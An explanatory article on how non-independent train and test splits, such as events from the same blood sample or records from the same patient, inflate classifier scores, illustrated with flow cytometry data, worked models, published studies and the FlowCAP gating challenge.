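# Non-independent train and test splits: how they inflate classifier performance, and how to design realistic held-out evaluations

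## What a held-out test measures, and what flow cytometry data look like

A classifier is a program that assigns each record in a dataset to one of a fixed set of categories, such as an email to spam or not spam, or a blood cell to a cell type. Developers usually build one by supervised learning, which fits the program to records that people have already labelled. To estimate how well it will do on unlabelled records, they hold back some labelled records during training and count the classifier's mistakes on them. If the held-back records come from the same patient, blood sample or instrument run as the training records, the train and test split is non-independent, and the held-out score usually makes the classifier look better than it is.

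Flow cytometry is a laboratory technique that measures cells one at a time, so a single tube of blood can yield tens of thousands of records. These data are useful for studying non-independent train and test splits, but this section first explains the logic of held-out testing.

### Training, validation and test data

Standard practice is to divide the labelled data into three parts. The classifier learns from the training data. The developer uses the validation data to choose between versions of the classifier, and the test data to estimate how well the chosen version will do.

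A simple classifier shows why one set cannot do all three jobs. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new record by majority vote among the K most similar training records. With K = 1 it makes no errors on its own training data, because the closest record to any training record is that record itself (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). The training score is therefore no help in choosing K. Scoring each K on separate validation records fixes that, but the winning K's validation score is slightly too high, because it won partly by happening to suit those particular records. An unbiased estimate needs a third set that had no part in the choice.

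A test set is no longer held out once a developer uses it to choose a classifier. For example, a developer might score the nearest-neighbour classifier on the test set, dislike the result, train a neural network, and keep the network because its test score is better. The network's test score is then biased too.

When labelled data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They split the data into parts called folds, train a classifier on all but one fold, and score it on the fold left out. They repeat this for each fold and average the scores. Seldin calls cross-validation a heuristic that is robust in practice but has no theoretical guarantees.

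### What the score is an estimate of

A classifier's average error on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of its error on future data from the same source. Swapping a test record for a new record from that source would not change the classifier, because neither record was used to build it. The classifier therefore has the same expected error on both records.

That argument assumes that the test records did not influence the classifier and that they come from the same distribution as the future records. The evaluator therefore has to specify which future records the test set represents. Leakage occurs when training draws on information that will not be available in the use the score is meant to predict. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) also treat a mismatch between the test set and the distribution that a scientific claim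 is about as a form of leakage.

Textbooks combine the conditions into one assumption, that records are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."). Identically distributed means all records, past and future, come from the same population in the same proportions. Independent means that, once you know that population, seeing one record doesn't help you guess another. Rolls of a die satisfy both.

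If the assumption held, the first thousand rows would make as good a test set as a random thousand. In practice, files have an order, such as alphabetical, so the usual advice is to shuffle the rows before splitting, unless the order carries useful information, as it does with dates.

The assumption can fail in two ways. If new data come from a different distribution, the score estimates the wrong quantity. If the records depend on one another, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than it would with independent records, or never converge to it. Cytometry data can have both problems at once.

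### From a tube of blood to a table

A technician first stains the cells with antibodies, proteins that each stick to one particular molecule. Each antibody carries a different fluorescent dye. Immunologists call the target molecules markers and give many of them a CD number. For example, T cells carry CD3, helper T cells also carry CD4, and cytotoxic T cells also carry CD8. *An Introduction to Automated Flow Cytometry Gating Tools and Their Implementation* (Verschoor, Lelic and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to explain the method.

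The instrument then forces the stained cells into a narrow stream of fluid, so they pass one or more lasers in single file. The laser light excites the dyes, and detectors behind optical filters record how brightly each dye glows. Other detectors measure the light each cell scatters. Forward scatter varies with the cell's size and side scatter with its internal complexity, as *Analysis of Individual Viral Particles by Flow Virometry* explains.

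A flow cytometer produces a table in which each row is an event, the measurements taken on a single cell or particle, and each column is a scatter or fluorescence channel. *Flow Cytometry Bioinformatics* (O'Neill, Aghaeepour and colleagues, 2013) gives the usual count as between the low thousands and the low millions of events per sample, where a sample is one physical specimen run through the instrument. The Normal Donors dataset is a typical size, with 30 samples, 12 columns and about 59,000 events in each sample. It comes from the FlowCAP challenge, a public comparison of automated methods for identifying cell populations.

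A few rows might look like this, with invented numbers and most of the columns left out:

| Sample | Event | Forward scatter | CD3 | CD4 | CD8 | Expert's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 410 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 | helper T cell |
| A | 2 | 395 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 | cytotoxic T cell |
| A | 3 | 430 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | other |
| B | 1 | 400 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | helper T cell |
| B | 2 | 415 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | other |

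The last column does not come from the instrument. Somebody has to supply it.

### Gating and batch effects

The traditional way to supply it is manual gating. An expert plots the events two channels at a time, draws a boundary (a gate) around a cloud of points, keeps the events inside it, and plots them on the next pair of channels. In the strategy that Verschoor and colleagues describe, the expert keeps events positive for CD45, which all white blood cells carry, then removes those with CD14, CD15 or CD19, which mark monocytes, neutrophils and B cells. The remaining events that carry CD3 are T cells, and a plot of CD4 against CD8 separates the helper cells from the cytotoxic ones.

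In the invented table, the CD3 threshold for a T cell has to be above 2.4 in sample A to exclude event 3, but below 2.2 in sample B to include the only T cell there. No single threshold works for both, so the expert sets a different one for each sample. Real experts adjust their gates for the same reason, and doing this by hand for every sample is much of the labour of gating.

The shift between A and B is a batch effect, a technical difference in measurements between samples caused by staining, instrument or date rather than biology. *GateNet* (Fisch, Heming and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a neural network for gating, lists variable staining and the decay of the laser and of the dyes' fluorescence among the causes. *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data* reports consistent differences in brightness between cytometers and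 a drift in their performance over 12 months. *An at-home blood collection device for remote immune monitoring* describes bringing one instrument back to the same settings on measurement days spread over a year and a half. Such careful calibration helps control the instrument, but staining can still vary.

An analyst also can't always tell a batch effect from biology. If sample B is dim in CD3, the stain may have been weak, or that patient's T cells may express less CD3. O'Neill and colleagues say that separating the two ranges from difficult to impossible.

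Experts also disagree about where the gates go. *Standardizing Flow Cytometry Immunophenotyping Analysis from the Human ImmunoPhenotyping Consortium* (Finak, Langweiler and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier exercise in which 15 institutions analysed the same samples with the same reagents. The results still varied between laboratories by 17 to 44% of their mean, and most of the observed variation came from gating. So a label in the last column depends on who drew the gates as well as on the cell.

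### Cells that share a tube

Two cells are independent if knowing one cell's measurements doesn't help you predict the other's. T cells from one tube of blood aren't independent, because they came from the same person, sat in the same stain, and passed the same laser within minutes of each other. If the first reads unusually dim on CD3, the second probably will too.

Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, describe data of this kind as the product of two-stage sampling: a researcher first draws specimens, then draws many cells from each. Their subject is gene expression, but the algebra carries over to a fluorescence channel. Write a cell's reading as an overall mean, plus a shift common to every cell in its sample, plus the cell's own deviation. If the shifts have variance σ_b² across samples and the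 individual deviations have variance σ_ε², then the correlation between two cells of the same sample is

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_ε²).

This is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between units. It runs from 0, where cells from the same sample are no more alike than cells from different samples, to 1, where they are identical. Cells are independent only at 0, which would require that samples do not differ at all. Researchers have also measured this correlation in gene-expression data. *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies* documents correlation among cells from the same individual in several datasets and cell types.

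A unit here is any source that makes records alike, and units can contain other units. Events belong to a sample, samples belong to a patient, and a laboratory processes samples from many patients in one run. The hospital dataset that Fisch and colleagues used has 127 samples, 64 of blood and 63 of cerebrospinal fluid, from only 55 patients, so some patients must have given blood more than once. Units don't always nest, because a patient who returns in six months may have samples in two runs. Other fields have similar groupings, such as a company's sales table with many rows per customer.

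The experiment by Finak and colleagues shows how much the upper layers can matter. They sent frozen blood cells from three healthy donors to nine laboratories, with identical dried reagents and a common protocol, and asked each laboratory to stain three replicates per donor. The analysis included results from seven laboratories, or 63 samples for each staining recipe. The T-cell recipe had a median of about 126,000 events per file, which gives roughly eight million rows, all from three people. Variation between replicates within a laboratory was on average 73% lower than variation between laboratories.

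How precisely a test set measures the error rate depends on how many of its records are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin proves, the chance that the error rate measured on n independent test records differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Suppose all 30 Normal Donors samples served as test data for a classifier trained elsewhere. If we treat their 1.77 million events as independent, the measured error rate lies within about 0.1 percentage points of the true rate with at least 95% probability. If we treat only the 30 samples as independent, the margin widens to 25 points. The 25-point margin is safe but pessimistic, because events in a sample resemble one another but are not copies. The 0.1-point margin assumes that ρ is zero.

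### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score a cytometry classifier against the expert's labels with the F1 score, computed separately for each cell population. Precision is the share of the classifier's events in a population that the expert also put there. Recall is the share of the expert's events in that population that the classifier also put there. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either one is low. A score of 1 means the classifier matched the expert's labels for that population exactly, including any mistakes in them.

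Take an invented sample of 10,000 events, 9,900 from a common population and 100 from a rare one:

| | Classifier says common | Classifier says rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert says common | 9,880 | 20 | 9,900 |
| Expert says rare | 60 | 40 | 100 |

For the common population, precision is 9,880 / 9,940 = 0.994 and recall is 9,880 / 9,900 = 0.998, so F1 is 0.996. For the rare population, precision is 40 / 60 = 0.667 and recall is 40 / 100 = 0.400, so F1 is 0.500.

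There are two common ways to combine these scores into one number. Weighted F1 multiplies each population's score by its share of the events: 0.99 × 0.996 + 0.01 × 0.500 = 0.991. Unweighted F1 is the plain mean, (0.996 + 0.500) / 2 = 0.748. A classifier that calls every event common has, by convention, an F1 of 0 for the rare population. Its weighted F1 is only slightly lower, at 0.985, but its unweighted F1 falls to 0.497.

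On the Normal Donors dataset, Fisch and colleagues report a weighted F1 of 0.936 for their network but an unweighted F1 of 0.796. The rarest of the dataset's eight populations makes up 0.074% of events, or about 44 cells in a sample of 59,000. Rare cells can matter to clinicians because they track progression in some diseases, and a weighted score can hide a complete failure to find them.

The drawback of unweighted F1 is that it depends heavily on very few events. Compared with a classifier that finds all 44 of those cells with no false positives, an otherwise identical one that misses ten would score about 0.016 lower on unweighted F1 and about 0.0001 lower on weighted F1 (ignoring the small effect on the populations to which those ten cells were wrongly assigned).

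## Why a classifier scores higher on sources it has already seen

Events from the same tube resemble each other, so a test score is less precise than the number of test events suggests. If the training data also contain events from that tube, the score can be biased upward as well, and adding more test events of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. The size of the bias, if any, depends on both the data and the classifier. A model with a single marker is enough to show when it occurs.

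### One marker, shifted from sample to sample

To turn the earlier formula for a cell's reading into a model of classification, replace the overall mean with the mean of the cell's type:

reading = class mean + shift of the sample + noise.

Suppose there are two equally common cell types, with class means of +1 and −1. Each cell has its own noise, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5. Each sample also has a shift, with an SD of 0.75, that moves all its cells up or down together. Among cells of one type, the intraclass correlation is 0.5625 / (0.25 + 0.5625) = 0.69.

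A classifier for this marker is a threshold. In a sample with shift b, the two types centre on b + 1 and b − 1, so the best threshold is halfway between them, at b. That threshold misclassifies a cell only if noise moves the cell more than 1 (two SDs) towards the other type. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1/0.5) = 97.7%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Accuracy doesn't depend on b, because the threshold shifts by the same amount as the sample.

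For a new sample with no labelled cells, b is unknown and the best fixed threshold is 0. The shift now acts as extra noise, so the total variance is 0.25 + 0.5625 = 0.8125 and the average accuracy is Φ(1/√0.8125), about 86.6%. Accuracy on an individual sample depends on its shift. It is 97.7% with no shift, 84.6% with a shift of 0.75, and only 58% with a shift of 1.5, because most cells of the lower type then lie above the threshold.

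An evaluator who fits a threshold on half of each sample's events and tests it on the other half will report 97.7%. That score is a fair forecast if an expert will also label some events in every future sample, but it is 11 points too high if future samples arrive unlabelled.

### When sharing a sample does little harm

Now suppose the developer pools the training events from all samples and fits one threshold, halfway between the two pooled class means. With many samples, the threshold lands near 0 and scores about 86.6% on both held-out events from the training samples and events from new samples. The same samples appear on both sides of the split, but this doesn't raise the held-out score because a single threshold can't distinguish one sample from another.

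With few samples, some bias remains even here, because the pooled threshold follows the average shift of the samples in the training data. With n samples, the accuracy is Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.5625(1 − 1/n))) on those samples and Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.5625(1 + 1/n))) on new ones. For 30 samples, the accuracy is 86.9% on the training samples and 86.4% on new ones, a negligible difference. For two samples, it is 91.5% on the training samples and 83% on new ones.

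The result changes if the data include a second channel that is unrelated to cell type but takes a slightly different value in each sample, such as the background glow in an unused detector. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes/no cuts, can use this channel to isolate one sample, then cut on the marker at the best threshold for that sample. The tree scores 97.7% on held-out events from the samples it trained on.

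On a new sample, the background reading will fall close to that of some training sample, and the tree will apply that sample's threshold. The threshold will be wrong by the difference between the two samples' shifts, which are unrelated, so the error has variance 2 × 0.5625 = 1.125. The tree's accuracy is Φ(1/√(0.25 + 1.125)), or 80.3%. The tree scores 11 points higher than the single threshold under an event-level split but 6 points lower on new samples, so a developer who relied on the event-level split would choose the worse classifier.

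A gain from a second channel would be real if the channel measured the shift itself, because a model could then use it to correct new samples too.

The bias is large only if the units differ and the model can exploit the differences. In the debate published as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), even the strongest critics of random splitting accept the second condition. They say there is no bias if the model cannot learn the variation between people, but that they have yet to see such a case in years of work with biomedical data.

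### Experiments where every person has every label

Those critics had run an experiment on this in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017). They used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. Each of its 10,299 records summarises 2.56 seconds of motion in 561 numbers. The task was to identify the activity. As in the marker model, one person's records carry several different labels, so recognising the person isn't enough to identify the activity.

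Saeb and colleagues trained random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote, and compared two kinds of cross-validation. Record-wise cross-validation assigns records to folds at random. Subject-wise cross-validation is a form of grouped cross-validation, which assigns whole units (here, people) to folds. They varied the numbers of people and folds, and repeated each setting 100 times.

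With two people and two folds, the subject-wise classifier was trained on one person and tested on the other, and its error rate was 27%. The error fell to 9% with 30 people, and levelled off at about 7% with 30 folds, where each classifier trained on 29 people. The record-wise error was already 2% with two people and stayed there regardless of the number of people or folds.

Some of that 27% is due to how little a classifier can learn from one person. But the record-wise figure is wrong for new users whatever the size of the dataset. A developer with two volunteers who relied on it would think the problem was nearly solved, when the error on a third person would probably be more than ten times higher.

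Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, found a similar gap in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They trained a neural network to decide whether 1.5-second segments from 14 epilepsy patients contained a seizure. Its accuracy was 79.1% when segments were split at random and 65.1% on patients whose data it had never seen. They suggest that the network may use different patterns to detect seizures in different patients, as the tree did with its separate threshold for each sample. Segments cut from the same seizure may also closely resemble one another.

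In a second experiment, Brookshire and colleagues trained a network to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from people with milder memory complaints, with 49 people in each group. Accuracy was 99.8% when segments were split at random and 53.0%, about chance, on new people. They attribute the larger gap to the fact that every segment from a person has the same label in this experiment, so a network can learn to associate each person's brain activity with a diagnosis.

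### One label per patient

This effect can raise the score well above chance even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose we have 20 patients with 50 records each and assign each patient a diagnosis by tossing a coin. We then hold out a random tenth of the 1,000 records and classify each by its nearest neighbour in the training data. If a patient's records resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's, the nearest neighbour is one of the roughly 45 training records from the same patient and has the same label, so the score is close to 100%. Even if the nearest neighbour belongs to the right patient only 90% of the time, the expected score is 95%, because a wrong match still gives the right label half the time.

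If whole patients are held out instead, the nearest neighbour always belongs to a different patient, and the expected score is 50%. A single run could easily give 40% or 60%, because the classifier is in effect guessing for 20 patients, not 1,000 records.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, randomly labelled 200 people as "Alzheimer's" or "healthy" and trained three image-recognition networks on two-dimensional slices of their brain scans. The networks scored 94 to 96% when the researchers split the slices randomly between training and test sets, but 49 to 53% when they held out whole people. With the true diagnoses, the same networks scored 94 to 99% on randomly split slices and 66 to 69% on new people. Since the scores on randomly split slices were about the same with real and invented labels, they are almost no evidence that the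 networks could detect Alzheimer's.

Saeb and colleagues explain the shortcut with an example about walking speed. Suppose two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to who is ill, because the slower healthy person walks more slowly than the faster patient. But if ten records from each person are split at random between the training and test sets, a classifier can learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and score 100%. Any stable trait would work the same way, and in the later debate they note that nose length would "diagnose" Parkinson's in a small enough study.

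They also ran a simulation to check both methods against the true error. Each simulated person had an illness effect, a personal shift and record-to-record noise, much as in the marker model. After cross-validation, they tested the trained classifiers on ten new simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the error on those people, but the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap was widest with four people and narrowed as they added more, but it was still there at 32.

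Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, varied the size of the shift between recordings. The paper is about identifying drones from their radio signals, where researchers often cut a few long recordings into many short segments. The simulation has two classes, each with eight recordings of 50 segments. One of the 20 features carries a weak class signal, which limits any classifier to about 65% accuracy on new recordings. The other 19 carry a shift that is constant within a recording and unrelated to the class. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls for the two classes) of a random forest.

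| SD of the recording's shift (noise SD = 1) | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.8% | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 49.7% |

With no shift, the score under random splitting and the accuracy on new recordings agree to within their margin of error. As the shift grows, the random-split score rises to 100% while accuracy on new recordings falls to chance, because the forest learns to identify recordings and makes little use of the one feature that would help on new ones.

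Shulman adds a third condition, that the real task must be hard. If a classifier already gets nearly everything right on new units, its score has little room to rise. A simulation in Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, is consistent with this. The simulated people differed from one another but the disease effect was strong, and the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97 with records split at random and 0.95 with people held out. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen ill case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

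The same preprint includes simulations with no disease effect. When people differed only in their averages, a random split gave an AUC of 0.89. Differences in spread between people, or correlation between one person's successive records, also raised the score. Random splitting did not inflate the score in the one case where all records came from a single distribution.

### Recognising the patient in real recordings

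A simulation can use random labels, but in real data a gap between the two kinds of split could have another cause. Max Little, a reviewer of the Saeb paper, argued that holding out whole people can leave too little training data, so that the classifier underfits and its error looks too high. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) presented a way to measure recognition directly. They call the problem identity confounding, meaning that the classifier links the diagnosis to the person's identity instead of to signs of the disease.

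In one experiment, researchers kept the random split but shuffled the diagnoses among people, so that all of a person's records still had the same label but the label was unrelated to their health. They then trained a random forest on the shuffled labels, measured its AUC on the held-out records, and repeated the process 1,000 times. A classifier can't learn the disease from shuffled labels, so if the AUC is still well above 0.5, it must be recognising people.

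One of their datasets came from mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They selected 11 men with the disease and 11 without, matched by age, who had each made at least 100 voice recordings. With shuffled diagnoses, the AUC centred on 0.95. In the 2017 preprint, an analysis of the same group gave an AUC of 0.952 with the real diagnoses and a median of 0.954 with shuffled ones. The classifier predicted the real diagnoses no better than the shuffled ones, so its high AUC was not evidence that it could detect Parkinson's. Underfitting can't explain this result, because the high AUC came from a split that didn't hold out any of the men.

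A test in which participants tapped on the phone's screen gave a more mixed result. The classifier again scored well above chance with shuffled diagnoses, but it scored higher with the real ones than with nearly all the shuffles (p = 0.014). It was recognising people and also picking up something about the disease.

*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar mixture in another set of Parkinson's voice data. The AUC was 0.892 when records were assigned to folds at random and 0.693 when each person's records were kept in one fold. The difference of 0.200 has a wide 95% confidence interval (0.087 to 0.330), but the interval excludes zero. Because 0.693 is well above chance, those recordings may carry some signal of the disease, though the random split overstated it.

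Classifiers can easily recognise individuals in some kinds of data. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers to identify which child had made a movement, instead of predicting the child's diagnosis. When the researchers split the records at random, the classifiers identified the right child every time.

Two reviews of published studies suggest that random splitting was common. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or smartphones to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 had split by record. Among the 47 papers with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% for those that split by record and 13.0% for those that split by person. These papers covered different problems, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the split. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63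 EEG studies and could confirm for only 17 that each person's data had stayed on one side of the split.

### Duplicates

If the noise in the marker model is zero, all cells of one type in a sample have the same reading, so the intraclass correlation is 1. A held-out record is then a copy of a training record, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with K = 1 classifies it correctly, just as it does the training data.

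Some records fall between sharing a source and being exact copies. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues, 2023) describes twins as noisy duplicates, because a model trained on one twin's brain scan can learn about the other twin's scan in the test data. Similarly, when researchers cut a long signal into overlapping windows, a random split can put identical stretches of the signal into both sets, as *Don't Push the Button!* (Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete, 2024) notes.

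The effect of exact duplicates is easy to calculate for a model that memorises its training data. If a fraction q of the test records have a copy in training with the same label, and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, its score is q + (1 − q)a. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series classification datasets, and found that 17 had at least one test series identical to a training series. In the worst case they list, PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series (37%) were copies. If all of those copies had matching labels, a memorising model that was right 80% of the time on new series would score 87%, and one that guessed between two equally likely classes on new series would score 69%.

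When Swelam and colleagues removed duplicates from the training sets and retrained a standard time-series classifier, its accuracy fell on several datasets. They also found 24 datasets where the test and training series shared a source in a way that made the split invalid for the task. They lacked the information to check 65 more, so the true number may be higher.

Exact copies are the easiest form of the problem to find and remove, since a computer can compare every pair of records. But deleting them still leaves other records from the same tube, patient or recording on both sides of the split. Even an exact copy barely helps a model that can't memorise. For example, the single pooled threshold, fitted to a million events, would hardly move if some of the test events were among them.

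### Why more data per sample, or a simpler model, does not fix it

Developers who see a large gap between training and test scores usually collect more data or simplify the model, but neither step makes an event-level score trustworthy.

Labelling more events per sample can widen the gap between accuracy on samples the classifier has seen and accuracy on new ones. Suppose the tree in the marker model sets each sample's threshold halfway between the means of its labelled events of each type. With one labelled event of each type per sample, it gets 94.9% on held-out events from those samples. With ten it gets 97.5%, and with thousands 97.7%. Going from one to thousands raises its accuracy on new samples only from 79.3% to 80.3%, because extra events from the training samples carry no information about the shift in a new sample. The gap therefore grows from 15.6 points to 17.4. Chaibub Neto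 and colleagues saw a version of this in the mPower data, where increasing the share of records used for training tended to make the classifiers better at identifying people.

Adding more sources reduces the inflation, though often slowly. With more people in the data, each one is harder to pick out. When Chaibub Neto and colleagues increased the number of people from 22 to 240, the AUC on shuffled voice data fell but remained well above 0.5. The larger group also had fewer recordings per person (at least 10 instead of at least 100), so the number of people may not be the only cause. In Shulman's simulation, with the shift at twice the noise, increasing the total number of recordings from 4 to 64 lowered the random-split score only from 99.9% to 97.2%. With 64 recordings, the accuracy on new recordings was 54.3%.

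Regularisation means restraining a model during training so that it fits a simpler pattern. In the marker model, this could mean setting the tree's threshold at a weighted average of the recognised sample's own best threshold and the pooled one. If w is the weight on the sample's own threshold, accuracy is Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.5625(1 − w)²)) on seen samples and Φ(1/√(0.25 + 0.5625(1 + w²))) on new ones.

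| Weight w on the recognised sample's own threshold | Held-out events from seen samples | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| 0.25 | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 80.3% |

Regularisation does shrink the gap, but the gap disappears only at w = 0, where the model ignores which sample an event came from.

Some precautions against overfitting leave substantial bias. Saeb and colleagues chose random forests partly because they are less prone to overfitting than many alternatives, but still got a record-wise error of 2%. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) tests a stronger precaution on leukaemia images. The researchers fixed the image features in advance, so that training could not tune them to individual patients, and fitted two conventional classifiers on top. Random splitting still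 raised the AUC of both by 0.039, from about 0.88 to about 0.92. They expect a larger gap for networks trained end to end on the images, but did not test this.

The developer also has to choose how much to regularise, normally by comparing scores on validation data. If the validation events come from the training samples, the best score in the table is at w = 1, which means no regularisation. By following a procedure meant to prevent overfitting, the developer would then choose the setting with the lowest accuracy on new samples.

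## The FlowCAP challenge and what changed when whole samples were held out

In the marker model, a classifier that has seen labelled events from a sample is 11 points more accurate on the rest of that sample than on a new one. FlowCAP, the best-known comparison of automated gating programs, included a contest that gave entrants this advantage, if the most specific account of its split is right. In 2023 Fisch and colleagues held out whole samples from one of the FlowCAP data sets. Their total is almost the same as the totals from 2013, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the old scores were too high. Better evidence comes from an experiment that tested a classifier both on the sample it had learned from and on other samples.

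### The design of FlowCAP-I

FlowCAP stands for Flow Cytometry: Critical Assessment of Population Identification Methods. From 2007 on, research groups published many gating programs, but each group used different test data and methods, so laboratories could not compare the programs. Program developers, users and instrument makers set up FlowCAP to score the programs on common data, and the organisers published the first results in 2013. In FlowCAP-I, entrants sorted the events of each sample into cell populations. In FlowCAP-II, entrants gave each sample a single label, such as leukaemia or no leukaemia, and the organisers held out whole samples for testing.

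The organisers collected five data sets for FlowCAP-I. Four contain human cells: blood from transplant patients at risk of graft-versus-host disease (GvHD), lymph node biopsies from patients with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma (DLBCL), blood from patients with West Nile virus (WNV), and cells from healthy volunteers (Normal Donors, or ND). The fifth contains mouse bone marrow from stem cell transplant experiments (HSCT). The GvHD set has 12 samples, and the DLBCL, HSCT and ND sets have 30 each. Before releasing the files, the organisers corrected for overlap between the dyes' colours, rescaled the readings and removed irrelevant events such as dead cells.

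Entrants could compete in four challenges, which differed in how much help they received:

- In Challenge 1, a program ran on every data set with settings fixed in advance.
- In Challenge 2, entrants could adjust the settings for each data set.
- In Challenge 3, they knew how many populations the expert had found.
- In Challenge 4, the only one for supervised programs, they had a quarter of the expert's labels to train on.

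The reference in every challenge was manual gating by the laboratory that had produced the data. The score was weighted F1, which the organisers called the F-measure. It compared each manually gated population with the program's group that matched it best.

Fourteen research groups submitted 36 sets of results. In Challenge 1, two programs tied for the best mean score over the five data sets, at 0.89. Adjusting the settings in Challenge 2 did not raise the best mean score. Knowing the number of populations improved the scores of seven of the eight programs that entered both Challenges 1 and 3. The programs in Challenge 1 used no labels, so labels cannot have leaked into them. Their scores are a baseline for judging how much the labels added in Challenge 4.

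Gates from one laboratory are a narrow reference, so the organisers also asked eight analysts from five institutions to re-gate the GvHD and HSCT samples, and combined their gates into a consensus. The programs ranked in broadly the same order against this consensus, and the same four led on the HSCT data. The analysts usually agreed about large populations but often disagreed about small ones.

### A quarter of the labels

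The table gives the Challenge 4 scores. The last row shows the best score that any single program reached on each data set in Challenge 1, without labels.

| Program | GvHD | DLBCL | HSCT | WNV | ND | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadialSVM | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| flowClust/Merge | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| FLOCK | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
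| Random forests | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| CDP | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Ensemble of all entrants | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Best program without labels | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

RadialSVM, a support vector machine that fits curved boundaries between the labelled populations, beat every program from Challenge 1 on four of the five data sets. Labels also raised flowClust/Merge's mean score from 0.77 in Challenge 1 to 0.90. But on the lymphoma samples, RadialSVM scored 0.84, while the best program without labels scored 0.93.

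How much of the gain would carry over to new samples depends on which quarter of the labels the entrants received. The organisers wrote only that they provided 25% of the labels "for each data set", which could mean every label in a quarter of the samples or a quarter of the labels in every sample. Fisch and colleagues describe an event-level split, in which entrants trained on 25% of the events in each sample and were scored on the remaining 75% of the same sample.

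The labels support that account. Fisch and colleagues noticed that the same population in the HSCT data can be labeled 2 in one sample and 3 in another. A classifier trained on some of these samples and tested on others would have learned contradictory labels, yet RadialSVM scored 0.98 on this data set. That score is much easier to explain if the training and test events came from the same samples.

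Under an event-level split, the Challenge 4 scores estimate how well a program will finish labelling a sample that an expert has partly labelled, which few laboratories need. A quarter of a typical Normal Donors sample is nearly 15,000 events, and no expert labels them one at a time. An expert's gates label every event in the file at once, so gating a quarter of a sample takes about as much work as gating all of it. A program therefore saves labour only if it can gate a sample that no expert has gated.

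The organisers concluded that automated methods were mature enough for reliable use. The Challenge 1 results are fair evidence for that, because those programs had to work without labels, as they would in practice. The Challenge 4 results are weaker evidence. How much each entrant gained from the shared samples would depend on whether it fitted one model to all the samples or a separate model to each, since the marker model's single pooled threshold gained almost nothing.

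### Neural networks with scores near 0.99

Later developers applied neural networks to gating, at first mostly for mass cytometry (often called CyTOF). This variant of flow cytometry tags antibodies with metals instead of fluorescent dyes and can measure more than 40 markers per cell. The data have the same form as flow cytometry data, and batch effects still occur.

DeepCyTOF, published in 2017, is a neural network that learns from the labelled events of a single sample. To cope with batch effects, it also learns to transform the readings of a new, unlabelled sample to resemble those of the training sample. Its developers reported very high accuracy on FlowCAP's Challenge 4. They also trained it on one of 16 replicate blood samples, measured on several instruments, and found 98% agreement between its output on the whole collection and manual gating of each sample. An event-level split can't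 explain this figure, because the program had labels from only one sample, but the developers chose the data themselves.

The team behind *optimalFlow*, a rival gating method, ran a similar test. They trained DeepCyTOF on one of seven samples and applied it to the others. DeepCyTOF needs the same cell types in every sample, so they first removed any type that wasn't in all seven. They kept every cell type when testing *optimalFlow*, and point out that this difference biased the comparison in DeepCyTOF's favour. A laboratory can't remove cell types from a new sample this way, because it doesn't know which types are present until someone has gated the sample.

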